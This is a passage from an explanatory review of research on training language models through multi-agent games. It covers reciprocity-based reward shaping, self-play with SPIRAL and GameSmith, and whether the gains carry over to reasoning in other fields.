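where B is the other player's advantage, S is the sum of the player's own earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting more, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose β is 1, and a generous request costs the player 3 points but gives the partner 5. If earlier rounds went well, with S = 2, the total is −3 + 5 × 2 = 7, so training reinforces generosity. If they went badly, with S = −2, it is −3 − 10 = −13, and training discourages it. The player learns to reward partners who have treated it well and to stop helping those who haven't, which is close to tit for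 tat.

Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other in Trust-and-Split. Against greedy agents they earned 26.2 to the opponent's 30.0, while unconditional cooperators earned only 17.5 to the opponent's 50.6. When the researchers trained new agents specifically to beat the first ones, the new agents learned to cooperate. An untrained model instructed to reciprocate did so in the prisoner's dilemma but fell short in the other two games. This is better evidence that the model lacked a skill, because knowing the principle wasn't enough when it also had to judge messages and divide goods.

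The correction isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all the successful runs used models from the Qwen2.5 family. When the researchers tried the method on Olmo3 7B without adjusting the settings, the model's output became garbled. The method also requires both players' rewards during training, which a developer has in a simulation but not when dealing with a real competitor.

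### Do the gains carry over?

*SPIRAL* (2025) reports that language models improved their general reasoning by playing zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, against themselves. Because each model played both sides, its opponent was always as strong as it was. Training against fixed opponents failed. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final result still teaches habits specific to each game, and proposes extra rewards for reasoning that could apply elsewhere, such as listing cases and calculating expected values.

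Training on a variety of games is another way to discourage tricks. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models invent new zero-sum games from three templates, based on placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards and negotiating over resources. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers discarded games where the two versions produced different results. This left 29 families of games, with 336 variants. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small base model, to imitate a larger model playing these games and then to play against itself. They measured its average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

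| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 45.5 |
| Imitation on the three *SPIRAL* games | 60.6 |
| Imitation on reasoning problems without games | 60.8 |
| Imitation on the new games | 62.5 |
| Imitation on the new games, then self-play | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and ordinary reasoning problems produced nearly as much of it as games did. Self-play added 2.4 points. Li and colleagues also found larger gains with more game families, which suggests that variety matters as well as the amount of play.

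These scores measure whether games improve reasoning in other fields. They don't show whether a model that has practiced one set of games bargains or deters better in another. The model that Nie and colleagues trained on small payoff tables also improved on larger ones, which is some evidence of this, though narrow, because the tables all posed the same kind of problem.

Models may also learn the wrong lesson from the games. GameSmith scores even negotiations as a win for one side and a loss for the other, so a model that practices on them never finds a deal that both sides prefer. Schelling thought that pure conflict was rare, and Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reward training goes wrong in games with common interests. A stronger test of transfer would be to train a model on generated games that mix conflict with common interest, then have it play unfamiliar ones against new opponents.

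Researchers could use the same setup to test whether reading about strategy makes practice more effective, as Anderson's theory of skill predicts. They would give equal amounts of self-play to two models that differed only in whether their training data included the literature on strategy. If the model trained on that literature improved faster, or learned to make credible commitments that the other never learned to make, the literature would have helped, even if both models had played equally badly at the start.
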